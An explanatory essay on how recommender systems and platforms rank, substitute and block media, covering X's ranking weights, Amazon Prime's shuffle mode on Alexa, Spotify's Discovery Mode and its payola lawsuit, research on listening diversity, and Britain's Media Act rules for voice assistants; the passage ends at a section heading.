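# How platforms decide what people watch and hear, and how little control users have

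## How platforms choose, replace and block media

Social networks, streaming services, voice assistants and televisions choose much of what their users watch and hear. A social network ranks posts, a streaming service fills a home screen with suggested programmes, a voice assistant picks a recording when someone asks for a song, and a television's maker decides which apps appear first. Recommender systems make many of these choices, using software that selects and orders items for each user based on predictions of what that user will do. The rest depend on licences, safety rules and commercial agreements, which determine what a service can offer at all.

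Platforms can affect what reaches a user by ranking, substituting or blocking items. Ranking sets the order of items, and therefore which ones a user is likely to see, because few people scroll to the end. Substitution means playing or showing something other than the item the user asked for, such as a song similar to the one a listener named. Blocking means refusing, removing or withdrawing an item so that the user cannot reach it on the service. For example, a service has blocked a film if a viewer bought it and can no longer open it. A film on the ninth row of the home screen is ranked low but not blocked, because anyone who knows the title can still search for it.

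The difference between ranking and blocking can be small. X (formerly Twitter) attaches safety labels to posts, and a filter separate from the ranking acts on those labels. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), examined code that X published in August 2026. Posts with certain spam labels stay visible to the author's followers, but X stops recommending them to people who don't follow the author. One label can confine a post to the author's own page. Such a post is still on the service, so X has not strictly blocked it, but a reader who doesn't follow the author would struggle to notice the difference.

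Defaults, the settings that apply unless the user changes them, strengthen platforms' power to choose, replace and block media. An app that opens on its ranked feed chooses for everyone who never looks for another tab. A music service that plays similar songs unless someone turns the feature off will substitute songs for nearly all its listeners, and a filter that is on by default blocks media for people who don't know it exists. Defaults matter more when fewer people change their settings, and few seem to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found that controls over ranking often get little use.

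### How a recommender works

Before ranking anything, a platform usually removes items that break its rules, a step called moderation, and then selects candidates, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The pool may hold billions of items, so a fast selection cuts it to a number that slower models can handle. On X, that number is about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the main feed, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code that the company released in 2025. Some of the posts come from accounts the user follows, and X finds the rest through models of the user's interests and past interactions.

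Machine-learning models then predict what the user would do with each candidate item. They separately estimate the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, share it or press "not interested". For a video, they may predict an amount, such as minutes watched. The system combines the predictions into one score per item and sorts the items by score.

In the configuration that Antipov describes, X then lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to no less than a quarter of its original value, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also spaces out similar posts to make the feed less monotonous, although this slightly lowers the total score.

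The user then watches, taps or scrolls past, and the service records the response. These records train the next version of the models that make the predictions. The service therefore has responses only to items that its earlier rankings picked. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this makes it hard even for a platform's own staff to work out how the quality of posts relates to engagement, meaning measured use such as watching, clicking, liking, sharing and returning.

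### The score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the general formula that most current recommenders follow. For a user *u* and an item *i*:

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × *f*ₖ(*u*, *i*)

Each *f* is usually the predicted probability or amount of one action, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. The score is the sum of each prediction multiplied by its weight. Some terms, such as the likelihood that an item breaks the rules, don't depend on the user.

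Suppose a streaming service is choosing which of two programmes to put at the top of a viewer's screen. Its models predict how long the viewer will watch each one and how likely the viewer is to say afterwards that it was worthwhile.

| | Predicted viewing | Chance of a "worthwhile" rating | Score from minutes alone | Score with 10 points × the chance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 12 minutes | 0.3 | 12 | 12 + 3 = 15 |
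| Programme B | 8 minutes | 0.8 | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

A wins when the videos are ranked by minutes alone, but B wins by 16 to 15 when the rating is added. The viewer and the predictions are the same in both columns. A takes the slot if the rating's weight is below 8, and B takes it if the weight is higher. Better data about the viewer would make the four predictions more accurate, but the service would still have to decide how many minutes a worthwhile rating should count for. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction about X's system. They describe predicting reactions as forecasting, and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform".

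Platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, which show different versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The tests that decide whether to launch a change usually run for one or two weeks, and Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to distrust such short tests. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that lowered the ranking of clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, so a two-week test would have favoured the change, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

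The actual weights that platforms give to likes, replies and other actions were a trade secret until Twitter published some of its code in March 2023. It was the first major social media platform to release its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In the newer August 2026 release, a like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing the post by copying its link 20. Marking a post "not interested" counts −43.2, and reporting it counts −234.

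The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have already liked or reported the post. X added this explanation to the code the next day, Antipov recounts, after many readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, and the weight for reports is large so that such a rare event still affects the score. If a viewer has a one in ten chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 points, while a one in ten thousand chance of reporting it subtracts about 0.02.

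The weights also keep changing. X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5 by August, as Li and Gao note. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release, reads the December weights as −55.72 for "not interested", a larger penalty than in August, and 0.708 for a like, up from 0.5. On that reading, the penalty had shrunk relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so a single published weight can easily mislead.

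Adding up the terms is a choice, and it lets enough of one predicted action make up for a complete lack of another. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable posts on X, which get more of their engagement from one-tap reactions and less from replies. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 American election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quotes before a post could spread widely reduced that advantage much more. The result depends on treating replies as thoughtful responses, which is debatable because, as Moehring and colleagues observe, people also write long comments when they are ranting.

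### Behaviour as a guide to what people want

Platforms base their predictions mostly on implicit signals, meaning behaviour they treat as a sign of preference, such as how long someone watches a video. Explicit signals are deliberate feedback, such as pressing "not interested" or answering a survey. Both are meant to show what the user wants, but they often conflict.

Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, writes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that watch time alone cannot reliably show why someone finished a video. They may have enjoyed it, been frightened by it or wanted to check whether it was true. Trattner imagines a person who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the person stops reading about the illness, but the feed may keep recommending stories about it. Comments are no clearer, since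 people comment both on things they like and on things they cannot stand.

Large volumes of clicks and views also over-represent fast, emotional responses, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), so a model trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they would choose on reflection. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He called this pattern natural. Moehring and colleagues dispute that description because creators learn what a ranking rewards and make more of it, so the engagement a platform measures is partly a result of its own design.

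Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard scores as unreliable. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary person, it was of higher quality than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. The researchers had excluded people whose words and behaviour agreed, so the study describes how people experience the gap but does not measure how common it is. Choosing for an imaginary reader is also easier than choosing for oneself late at night. Stated preferences, what users say they want, are also distorted because people like to sound serious when asked.

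Platforms still rely on behaviour, partly for the practical reason that data on it is plentiful. Every scroll produces a record, while a survey asks a small fraction of users about a tiny fraction of what they saw. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Platforms can train models to predict the missing answers, but one platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

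Ranking by predicted engagement also keeps people on the service. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. On services funded by advertising, more use brings in more revenue and more data for targeting ads.

Platforms still choose which behaviour to count. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking purely for clicks and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but in the longer term more people kept coming back.

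These problems don't justify getting rid of recommenders. Nobody can search a catalogue of millions of items unaided, and a search box helps only people who can already name what they want. A chronological feed also follows a rule, one that favours whoever posts most often. Moehring and colleagues say it therefore rewards behaviour resembling spam.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a mathematical model in which a weak recommender often defaults to the popular title. As the recommender improves, it more often finds the title that suits a particular viewer best, and some people who would otherwise have watched nothing watch that title. This gain depends on the assumption that a recommendation by itself makes a title more attractive. The viewer is better off if the added appeal represents being spared the trouble of searching,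 but if it represents persuasion, the model shows only that the viewer watched more.

### Four tests of control

User control means the power to get, exclude, know about and contest what a service delivers. Smart speakers, feeds and film libraries can all be judged by whether they give users these four powers.

One test of user control is whether people can get a specific item they ask for. A platform with a heavily ranked feed can still pass if its search works and returns that item. A platform fails if it substitutes something else, such as a cover version for the recording the listener named, even if the substitution is well meant and the listener may enjoy it. Blocking the item also fails the test, though it is sometimes justified, as with illegal material.

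X removes posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts before ranking begins, so no score can bring them back. Choosing "Not interested" only feeds into the ranking formula, where enough predicted replies and shares can outweigh it. Trattner wants services to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice, and to keep a pause in force even if the user reads one related article. A general reset is different because the system starts learning again from whatever the user does next. Carroll and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that "see less often" buttons and similar controls are often ineffective even when people use them. Researchers can test such controls by rejecting a topic and counting how often it returns, as they have done on TikTok.

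Published code gives users only limited help in learning what a service withheld or replaced, and why. Bekavac and Mayer traced the finished feed back through about 615,000 lines of X's 2025 code release and found 13 places where the code relied on a model, service, list of labels or setting that the company had not published. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published working weights and its code for limiting visibility, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

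In August 2026 X also began testing a tool that lists the labels limiting an account's posts. X said this would let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The tool informs the person who wrote a post but not those who would have liked to read it, and most users of most services are readers, viewers and listeners.

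A user who objects to a platform's decision can try to contest it or leave. Contesting it works only if someone has the power to reverse the decision, and European law requires platforms to let users challenge some removals. How much a user loses by leaving varies widely. A listener who changes music services finds mostly the same songs and has to rebuild some playlists. A viewer who leaves the shop where they bought 200 films may lose the films, and someone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people on it. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms offer an easily accessible choice between recommenders, which would let users stop using a ranking without giving up their accounts.

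## Music services that play something other than the song requested

In November 2022, Amazon began answering many requests for a specific song with a mix of songs. The change affected members of Prime, its subscription that combines delivery with video and music. Members had been able to choose and play any of about 2 million songs. Amazon expanded the catalogue to 100 million, without advertisements or an extra charge, but put most of it in shuffle mode, where the service chooses the tracks and their order (Amazon, 2022).

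Members who wanted to keep choosing which songs played needed a second subscription, Amazon Music Unlimited. It cost $8.99 a month on top of Prime, which was $14.99 a month or $139 a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Music's full library is now free to Prime members*. Amazon had raised the annual Prime fee from $119 earlier that year, according to Paul's *If you have Amazon Prime, you can now listen to 100 million songs for free*.

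### From a spoken request to a song

Hubert Johnson, 79, was one of several customers who described the change in Fox Business' *Alexa, that isn’t Elvis! New music shuffle irks Amazon Prime users*. He had a playlist of Elvis Presley's 1950s music, which he called "Early Elvis" and played on Echo speakers, which run Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

When Johnson asks for the playlist, Alexa has to match his words to an item, and his subscription then determines how that item plays. An Unlimited subscriber would hear the playlist itself, but a Prime member gets "a mix of the requested music and other similar music", according to Amazon's *What is Shuffle Mode vs. On-Demand Playback?*. Johnson's speaker began switching to similar artists, who in a test by The Wall Street Journal included Ritchie Valens and Bill Haley, and he kept telling it to stop. He could skip their songs, but Amazon limits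 skips in most cases, so he couldn't count on skipping until Presley came back.

Amazon exempts some music from these rules, including its All-Access playlists, which it tailors to each listener's tastes.

| What a Prime member asks for | How it plays under the current rules |
|---|---|
| Most artists, albums and playlists | Shuffled, with similar music mixed in and a limit on skips |
| An All-Access playlist in the app | On demand, with no skip limit, and available to download |
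| An All-Access playlist on an Echo | Shuffled |
| Selected family and worship songs | On demand |

Members can also make one of their own playlists All-Access. They can switch to a different playlist every seven days and make up to ten changes a day to the current one, according to Amazon's *What Are All-Access Playlists?*. Bob MacLeod had arranged Beethoven's symphonies in numerical order and found that the app now shuffled them. Making that playlist All-Access would help in the app but not on an Echo, where even All-Access playlists shuffle. MacLeod went back to music he had copied from his CDs years earlier.

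Dustin Bingham, who owned eight Echo speakers, asked for Michael Bublé. He heard one Bublé song, then a song he had never heard, and wondered whether something was broken. He moved all but one of the speakers to his garage, bought two Google speakers and subscribed to YouTube Music. Mike McKenna, who had spent years building playlists, stopped using his music service when he could no longer pick a song from them.

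Reporters look for people with complaints, so these accounts don't show how many customers minded. According to the data company Antenna, Amazon's share of music subscriptions fell from 21 per cent in January 2022 to 17 per cent in November. The change to the service took effect only in November, so the fall doesn't show whether anyone left because of it.

Amazon told Fox Business that it was responding to customers who wanted a larger catalogue, even if most of it played in shuffle mode. Prime members who mostly want background music did gain, because the number of artists available to them rose from 225,000 to 7 million. Yakov Berger, a musician who uploads his own work, thought that listeners would now find artists like him more easily.

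Amazon has kept the basic rule for four years and still describes the Prime benefit as 100 million tracks in shuffle mode. Amazon Music Unlimited normally costs £11.99 in Britain, according to *Amazon Music offers new Black Friday deal with three months' free listening* (Garrett, 2026).

Amazon has cut the Prime benefit further in India, where members lost advertisement-free listening and downloads on 2 July 2026, according to RouteNote's *Amazon Prime Music changes in India*. They can pay ₹99 a month for Unlimited or use a free shuffle service with advertisements, which is also open to people without Prime. Tech Times' *Amazon Music Will Reportedly Get Ads, Remove Downloads For Select Prime Members* (2026) reported that Amazon said the change applied only to India, although the customer who first posted the notice was in Australia.

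### A cheaper plan or a loss of control

Amazon's rules can look like an ordinary difference between a cheap plan and an expensive one, which would make Johnson's complaint about the price. Prime members do not pay separately for music, they have access to fifty times as many songs as before, and Amazon openly sells on-demand play. Someone who joined Prime in 2026 after reading the terms has lost nothing.

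But Johnson did not join in 2026. He and the others had made playlists and bought speakers when their paid membership included on-demand play. Amazon could have kept the original 2 million songs on demand and added the other 98 million in shuffle mode. The cost of licences may have ruled that out, but Amazon's stated reason, that customers wanted more songs, doesn't explain why they had to give up control over the songs they already had.

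Cheaper plans also usually leave content out, whereas Amazon substitutes something else. If Alexa said that Johnson's plan didn't cover "Early Elvis" and played nothing, he would know why he couldn't hear it. When it plays Bill Haley instead, Johnson has to work out whether Alexa misheard him, the recording is missing or he needs to pay more. Bingham suspected a fault, and McKenna searched online repeatedly before he understood what had happened.

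A screen makes it easier to work out why the requested song didn't play. A Prime member who taps a song that the plan no longer plays on demand sees an advertisement for Unlimited, which reveals the reason. A search on a screen can also list several recordings of the same song for the user to choose from. A speaker plays one result, and a listener who doesn't like it has to think of another request without seeing the alternatives.

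Steffens, Dinneen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Alexa, play metal’*, surveyed 248 people, online and in a laboratory, about using voice assistants to play music. The participants described 653 situations, and the researchers sorted their commands into 11 types. Most were for finding music or finding it again. Voice assistants had some benefits, but they gave little support for browsing and other usual ways of managing a collection.

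The study did not test Amazon's shuffle rule, but it helps explain why the rule annoys people more on a speaker. Someone who wants a particular piece of music has little use for a similar one, and a speaker gives them few ways to keep looking.

Listeners lose control because Alexa plays a substitute as though it fulfilled their request. If Alexa declined requests that the plan didn't cover and offered something similar, listeners would know what they were being sold, and the price difference would be unremarkable. Amazon wouldn't have to change the price of either subscription to do this. Britain has legislated to make major voice assistants play the radio station a listener asks for, but the law doesn't extend to individual songs. A listener who wants a song on an Echo without substitutes has to pay Amazon more or go to another company, as Bingham did.

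### Paid promotion in Spotify's recommendations

A paying Spotify subscriber who chooses an album hears that album. When it ends, a feature called Autoplay continues with recommended songs unless the listener has turned it off. Spotify also chooses the songs for Spotify Radio, which plays music related to a starting point, and for personalised playlists such as Daily Mix. Under a programme called Discovery Mode, which began in 2020, record labels and artists can give up part of their income to make Spotify more likely to recommend a song in these places.

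An artist or label chooses songs during one month, and the promotion starts on the first day of the next. Spotify charges no upfront fee but keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties from streams of those songs in the places where Discovery Mode operates. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these as Radio, Autoplay and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes. Streams elsewhere, including those from the editorial playlists that Spotify's staff compile, earn the full royalty.

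Suppose a song earns its owner $1,000 a month from Radio, Autoplay and Mixes. After the commission, it would earn $700 from the same number of streams. Streams there would have to rise by about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to restore the $1,000, unless new listeners also played the song elsewhere on Spotify. The benefit also depends on rivals not enrolling their songs. If every label enrolled every song, none would gain an advantage, and all would earn less from the same streams.

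Discovery Mode works like an extra term in the general formula for a recommender's score, a bonus that depends on a deal with the song's owner. If two songs score 60 and 58 for a listener, any bonus above 2 points puts the second one first. Spotify says that enrolling a song raises its chance of being recommended but doesn't guarantee it. The company also says that it recommends only songs the listener will very probably enjoy, and that it takes account of listeners who don't engage with a promoted song. It gives no figure for the bonus, so outsiders can't tell whether Discovery Mode only decides between songs with nearly equal scores or lifts songs above many that would suit the listener better.

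Spotify describes the programme on a page for listeners, last updated in March 2026, and says that "commercial considerations" may influence recommendations. Its terms of use, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*, contain a similar warning about how content is selected and placed. In the app, listeners can find a notice by opening a menu about recommendations within a personalised playlist. Listeners who look can therefore learn that paid promotion exists, but the notice does not identify the songs it affected.

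Few listeners are likely to look into how a service chooses what it plays. In a British government report based on a poll of about 4,000 adults, 18 per cent of listeners said they completely understood how music recommendations work and 25 per cent said they didn't understand them at all, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Porcaro and Monaldi interviewed 21 Italian listeners for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) and found that even people who knew the platforms well could lack a critical understanding of how recommendations reached them.

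Listeners have some control over the results. They can turn off Autoplay, mark a recommendation as unwanted or hide a track from a playlist, and paying subscribers can "snooze" a track to stop Spotify from suggesting it for 30 days. Spotify lists no control that switches off the Discovery Mode bonus.

#### The comparison with payola

Critics call Discovery Mode payola, the old name for paying someone to promote a record. American record companies paid radio presenters to play their songs in the 1950s, and one presenter admitted taking $12,000 in 1958. In 1960 Congress made it a crime to conceal such payments, with a penalty of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A station could still take money for playing a record as long as it told its audience.

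Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber in New York, sued the company in November 2025. In her complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v. Spotify USA Inc* (2025), her lawyers argue that hidden promotion deceives people who pay $11.99 a month for recommendations "made just for you". They say a general notice doesn't fix this, because listeners still can't tell a promoted song from one Spotify would have recommended anyway.

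Spotify called the lawsuit "nonsense". In a statement quoted by Rolling Stone India, it said Discovery Mode "doesn't buy plays" and "doesn't affect editorial playlists", and that the app and website disclose it clearly.

Spotify is right that no label can buy a fixed number of plays, but a higher chance of recommendation across millions of listeners produces more plays. Otherwise, labels would have no reason to accept a lower royalty. The comparison with payola is also weaker because Spotify runs the programme openly as a company, while the radio presenters took secret payments. The comparison is strongest on disclosure, because the 1960 law was meant to let audiences know about the payment behind a particular record, and Spotify tells its listeners only that such arrangements exist.

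The evidence about Capolongo's own recommendations is thin. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept hearing Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. A recommender that favours popular songs could produce the same result without any paid promotion. Her lawyers also argued that only the major labels could realistically afford the lower royalty. But artists distributed by CD Baby and DistroKid, which serve independent musicians, can also enrol. Artists need at least 25,000 monthly listeners to take part, which excludes beginners.

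No court has decided whether Discovery Mode deceives listeners. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent Capolongo's claim to arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts, and paused the court case until the arbitration ends. He also dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other subscribers. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, he reasoned that Capolongo had agreed to Spotify's terms when she opened her account in 2021 and kept using the service after the company notified her of new terms in 2023 and 2025. The terms require users to bring claims individually.

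She had sought between about $5 and $21 for herself, and an order making Spotify disclose when payment influences a recommendation. Hardly anyone would go through arbitration for $21 alone. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* therefore suggests the ruling may matter more than the accusation, because it upheld a system that Spotify had designed for handling complaints against itself. Law firms can partly solve this problem by gathering many individual claims. Labaton Keller Sucharow sought them with an advertisement, *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026), which told users they might be entitled to $500 or more. The firm has since stopped taking new clients for these claims.

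Public authorities do not depend on subscribers' contracts in the same way. On 22 April 2026 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced formal demands for information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation* reports that he wants to know whether undisclosed payments affect playlists or recommendations. The law firm Benesch says the state may not have to prove that a company intended to deceive listeners or that they relied on what it told them. That would make the state's case easier than a private lawsuit, but the demands are an early step, not a finding against any of the five companies.

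### Whether recommendations narrow what people hear

Gilbert + Tobin note that, in the British report, streaming companies said recommendations guide only about 30 per cent of listening and users choose the rest themselves. That share is still enough to affect the range of what people hear, and researchers have tested this directly on Spotify.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, which ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. Four of the paper's six authors worked for Spotify. Before the experiment, none of the users had played or followed a podcast on the service. They all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model chose the ten based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw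 the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

Personalised suggestions raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9 per cent. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Users who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which rises as someone spreads their listening more evenly over more categories. If *s* is the share of a user's plays in category *c*, then:

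entropy = −Σ *s*(*c*) × ln *s*(*c*)

Someone who plays only comedy scores 0. Someone who splits their plays equally between comedy and news scores about 0.69, and someone who splits them equally among four categories scores about 1.39. Spotify had 13 categories at the time.

Among users who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. This comparison alone doesn't prove that personalisation narrowed anyone's listening, because the personalised row also drew in people who would not otherwise have listened. A fuller version of *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* estimates that personalisation lowered entropy by 11.3 per cent among people who would have played a podcast either way.

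Users' choices also became less alike. A measure of how far each person's choices departed from the group's average rose by 6 per cent, from 0.710 to 0.753. Personalised suggestions led each person towards fewer kinds of podcast, and those kinds differed from person to person, whereas popular suggestions had led people towards the same podcasts.

The effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the two-week experiment ended, according to data that Holtz and colleagues collected until mid-July. The experiment was too short to measure what years of recommendations do. It also had no group that chose what to play without recommendations, so it shows only that one kind of recommendation produced narrower listening than another.

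Holtz and colleagues cite observational research on Spotify which found that listeners heard a wider range of music when they chose it themselves than when they followed recommendations. Those whose listening became more varied over time did so by relying less on recommendations. This could partly reflect when people let the service choose. Someone who wants two hours of quiet piano music while working may use recommendations because they want everything to sound alike.

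Researchers working with the French streaming service Deezer compared its users' listening with the playlists of about 30 popular French radio stations. Users who often followed Deezer's algorithmic recommendations heard a wider variety of tracks, and less popular ones, than most FM music stations play, according to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research organisation. This is compatible with the Spotify findings, because a recommender can offer more variety than a radio station with a short playlist and still offer less than listeners would find unaided.

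Results also differ depending on whether researchers study individual listeners or all listeners together. MSI's *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?* summarises research in which algorithms appeared to make listeners more alike and to favour promoted artists, while streaming as a whole expanded what people listened to and left overall variety largely unchanged. The finding that algorithms made listeners more alike conflicts with the podcast experiment, in which personalisation made users less alike. But the podcast model recommended an unfamiliar kind of programme to newcomers and was compared with a list of the most popular choices, so both findings may be right for their own settings.

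Recommendations can also change what musicians release. *Music Ex Machina* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, uses an economic model to estimate what would happen if Spotify recommended songs at random. Fewer songs would enter the market, and listeners would be 4 per cent worse off by the model's measure of welfare. Songs would be 33 seconds longer on average and vary more in length. If Spotify instead recommended whatever was popular and ignored individual taste, listeners would be 13 per cent worse off. By this estimate, recommenders have made recorded music more uniform but have also brought listeners more songs that suit them.

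Local music may suffer even if listeners as a whole gain. Will Page, a former chief economist of Spotify, found that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia fell by 30 per cent between 2021 and 2024. He blamed algorithms that recognise a song's language but ignore where it comes from (Malik and Morrow, 2026, *Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music?*). But the figure counts all streams, including songs people searched for by name, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to algorithms rather than a change in what Australians wanted to hear.

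Spotify researchers and a University of Toronto computer scientist found that a recommender could encourage more varied listening by steering people towards less popular songs, without affecting engagement, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems*. By contrast, Spotify built the podcast model in the 2019 experiment solely to get more people to play podcasts.

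## Rules for voice assistants and connected televisions

From 2027, Britain's Media Act 2024 will require the three main voice assistants to play the radio station a listener asks for. It also makes the companies behind popular connected televisions (sets and devices that run streaming apps) give a visible place to the apps of the BBC and other public service broadcasters. Only the television duty affects what people see before they have asked for anything.

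About 87 per cent of people in Britain listen to the radio every week, and 18 per cent of all radio listening goes through a voice-activated device, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026). Radiocentre (2024), which represents commercial radio companies, wanted the law to stop voice assistants from sending listeners to rival services run by Apple or Google, charging stations for access, or laying their own advertisements over a station's output.

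In a later response to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Radiocentre said it worried more about speakers than about search engines because a speaker plays a "single, pre-selected result". Radiocentre mostly described what the technology companies would be free to do without a law and offered little evidence that they were already doing it.

### What an assistant must do

The Media Act added section 362BI to the *Communications Act 2003*, Britain's main broadcasting statute. The section applies to any "designated radio selection service", a voice assistant that the government has formally named because many people use it to hear the radio. The section protects stations that have joined an official list.

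The assistant's provider must take all reasonable steps to ensure that listeners can select and play a listed station by speaking. It does not have to guarantee that every request works, so it has not necessarily broken the law if the assistant mishears someone over background noise. But a provider that sent every request for a station to its own music service would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps.

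Nothing may play before the station except brief identifications of the station and of any other service that supplies the stream, and advertisements the station has agreed to. Once the station is playing, the provider must take all reasonable steps to avoid interrupting it.

A station can also choose whether its stream reaches the speaker through its owner's app, such as BBC Sounds or Global Player, or through an aggregator such as TuneIn or Radioplayer, which carries many stations. *Radio prominence on Smart speakers*, a report by the research company MTM based on device tests in 2022 and a survey, noted that direct connections through their own apps give the big broadcasters better access to data and more ways to make money. Listeners hear the same programme either way, but some apps make them link an account first, which many of the listeners MTM studied found frustrating.

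The provider can't charge a station for any of this, or sign an agreement under which the station pays.

The rules on routes, introductions and interruptions do not require an assistant to override a user's preferences about how it works. Someone who has set a speaker to use TuneIn can therefore keep using it, even if the station would prefer its own app. This exception does not cover the basic duty to make the station available, so a company couldn't leave a station out because of a listener's general settings.

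### Which assistants the rules cover

The government can designate a voice assistant only if a significant number of people in Britain use it to listen to online radio. Ofcom set the threshold at 700,000 users. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri passed it, and together account for about 95 per cent of the people who listen to online radio through a voice assistant. The final version of Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025), dated March 2026, recommended designating all three.

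A threshold for each assistant works well while three companies dominate. Radiocentre worried that it would miss services if listeners spread across more assistants. Ten assistants with 600,000 radio users each would serve up to six million people, but none would meet the threshold. Radiocentre asked Ofcom to consider Samsung's Bixby and the versions of Alexa that carmakers install under other names, and to monitor chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The government can ask Ofcom for a new report at any time if the market changes.

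The more pressing question was how to treat assistants rebuilt around generative AI. If a designation applied only to the original Alexa, Amazon could have avoided the rules by upgrading its customers to Alexa+. The government concluded that the two were one service because customers keep the same terms of use and privacy policy, most get Alexa+ through Prime at no separate fee, and their existing routines and connected devices still work. Amazon had also said that 97 per cent of the 600 million Alexa devices sold could support the new version.

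These reasons are mostly about continuity for the customer, and they are persuasive for someone whose speaker has been upgraded overnight and who still expects it to play Radio 4. The UK government's draft regulations also treat companies in the same group as one, so Amazon could not avoid the rules by moving Alexa to another subsidiary. In July the government expected to treat Google Gemini and an AI version of Siri in the same way. The designation confirmed in November includes Gemini as well as Alexa+, according to RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026).

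The rules leave a gap for assistants with screens. Ofcom had noted that an assistant falls outside the legal definition if it responds with a link to tap instead of playing a station. Radiocentre feared that the company behind a device with a screen could therefore answer a spoken request with a list of options that included its own music service. A list gives listeners more choice than a single result and lets them see what they are choosing. But the company would still decide the order, and someone driving or washing up needs the station to start without another step.

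### When the rules start

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Most of the new radio provisions come into force, but not section 362BI |
| 19 March 2026 | Ofcom recommends designating Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri |
| 15 July 2026 | The government proposes to designate them, including AI versions |
| September 2026 | Ofcom consults on a draft code of practice |
| 12 November 2026 | The government confirms the designations |
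| April 2027 | Reported start of the protections |
| Spring 2027 | Ofcom expects to issue the final code |

The last two dates leave it unclear when listeners can rely on the rules. RadioToday's *Ofcom proposes smart speaker rules for radio* (2026) reports that Ofcom is considering giving the companies three months to comply once the code takes effect. The dates are consistent if the legal duties begin in April and the three months are time to adjust. The companies would then have until about the start of July if the code took effect on 1 April, or until mid-August if it took effect in mid-May.

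A regulator's code cannot postpone a duty already in force, so Ofcom would probably give the extra time by delaying enforcement. Stations also have to notify Ofcom and join its register before the rules protect them. The draft code says a newly registered station should normally be available within one month, and a small station that registered late could easily miss the summer.

The code will be voluntary. Under the *Communications Act 2003*, a company that follows the recommended actions counts as having complied with the duties. A company that uses another method is not in breach for that reason alone, but it would have to show that it meets the statute, and Ofcom could investigate. Amazon, Google and Apple therefore have a strong reason to follow the code, though they don't have to build their assistants alike.

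### An unclear request

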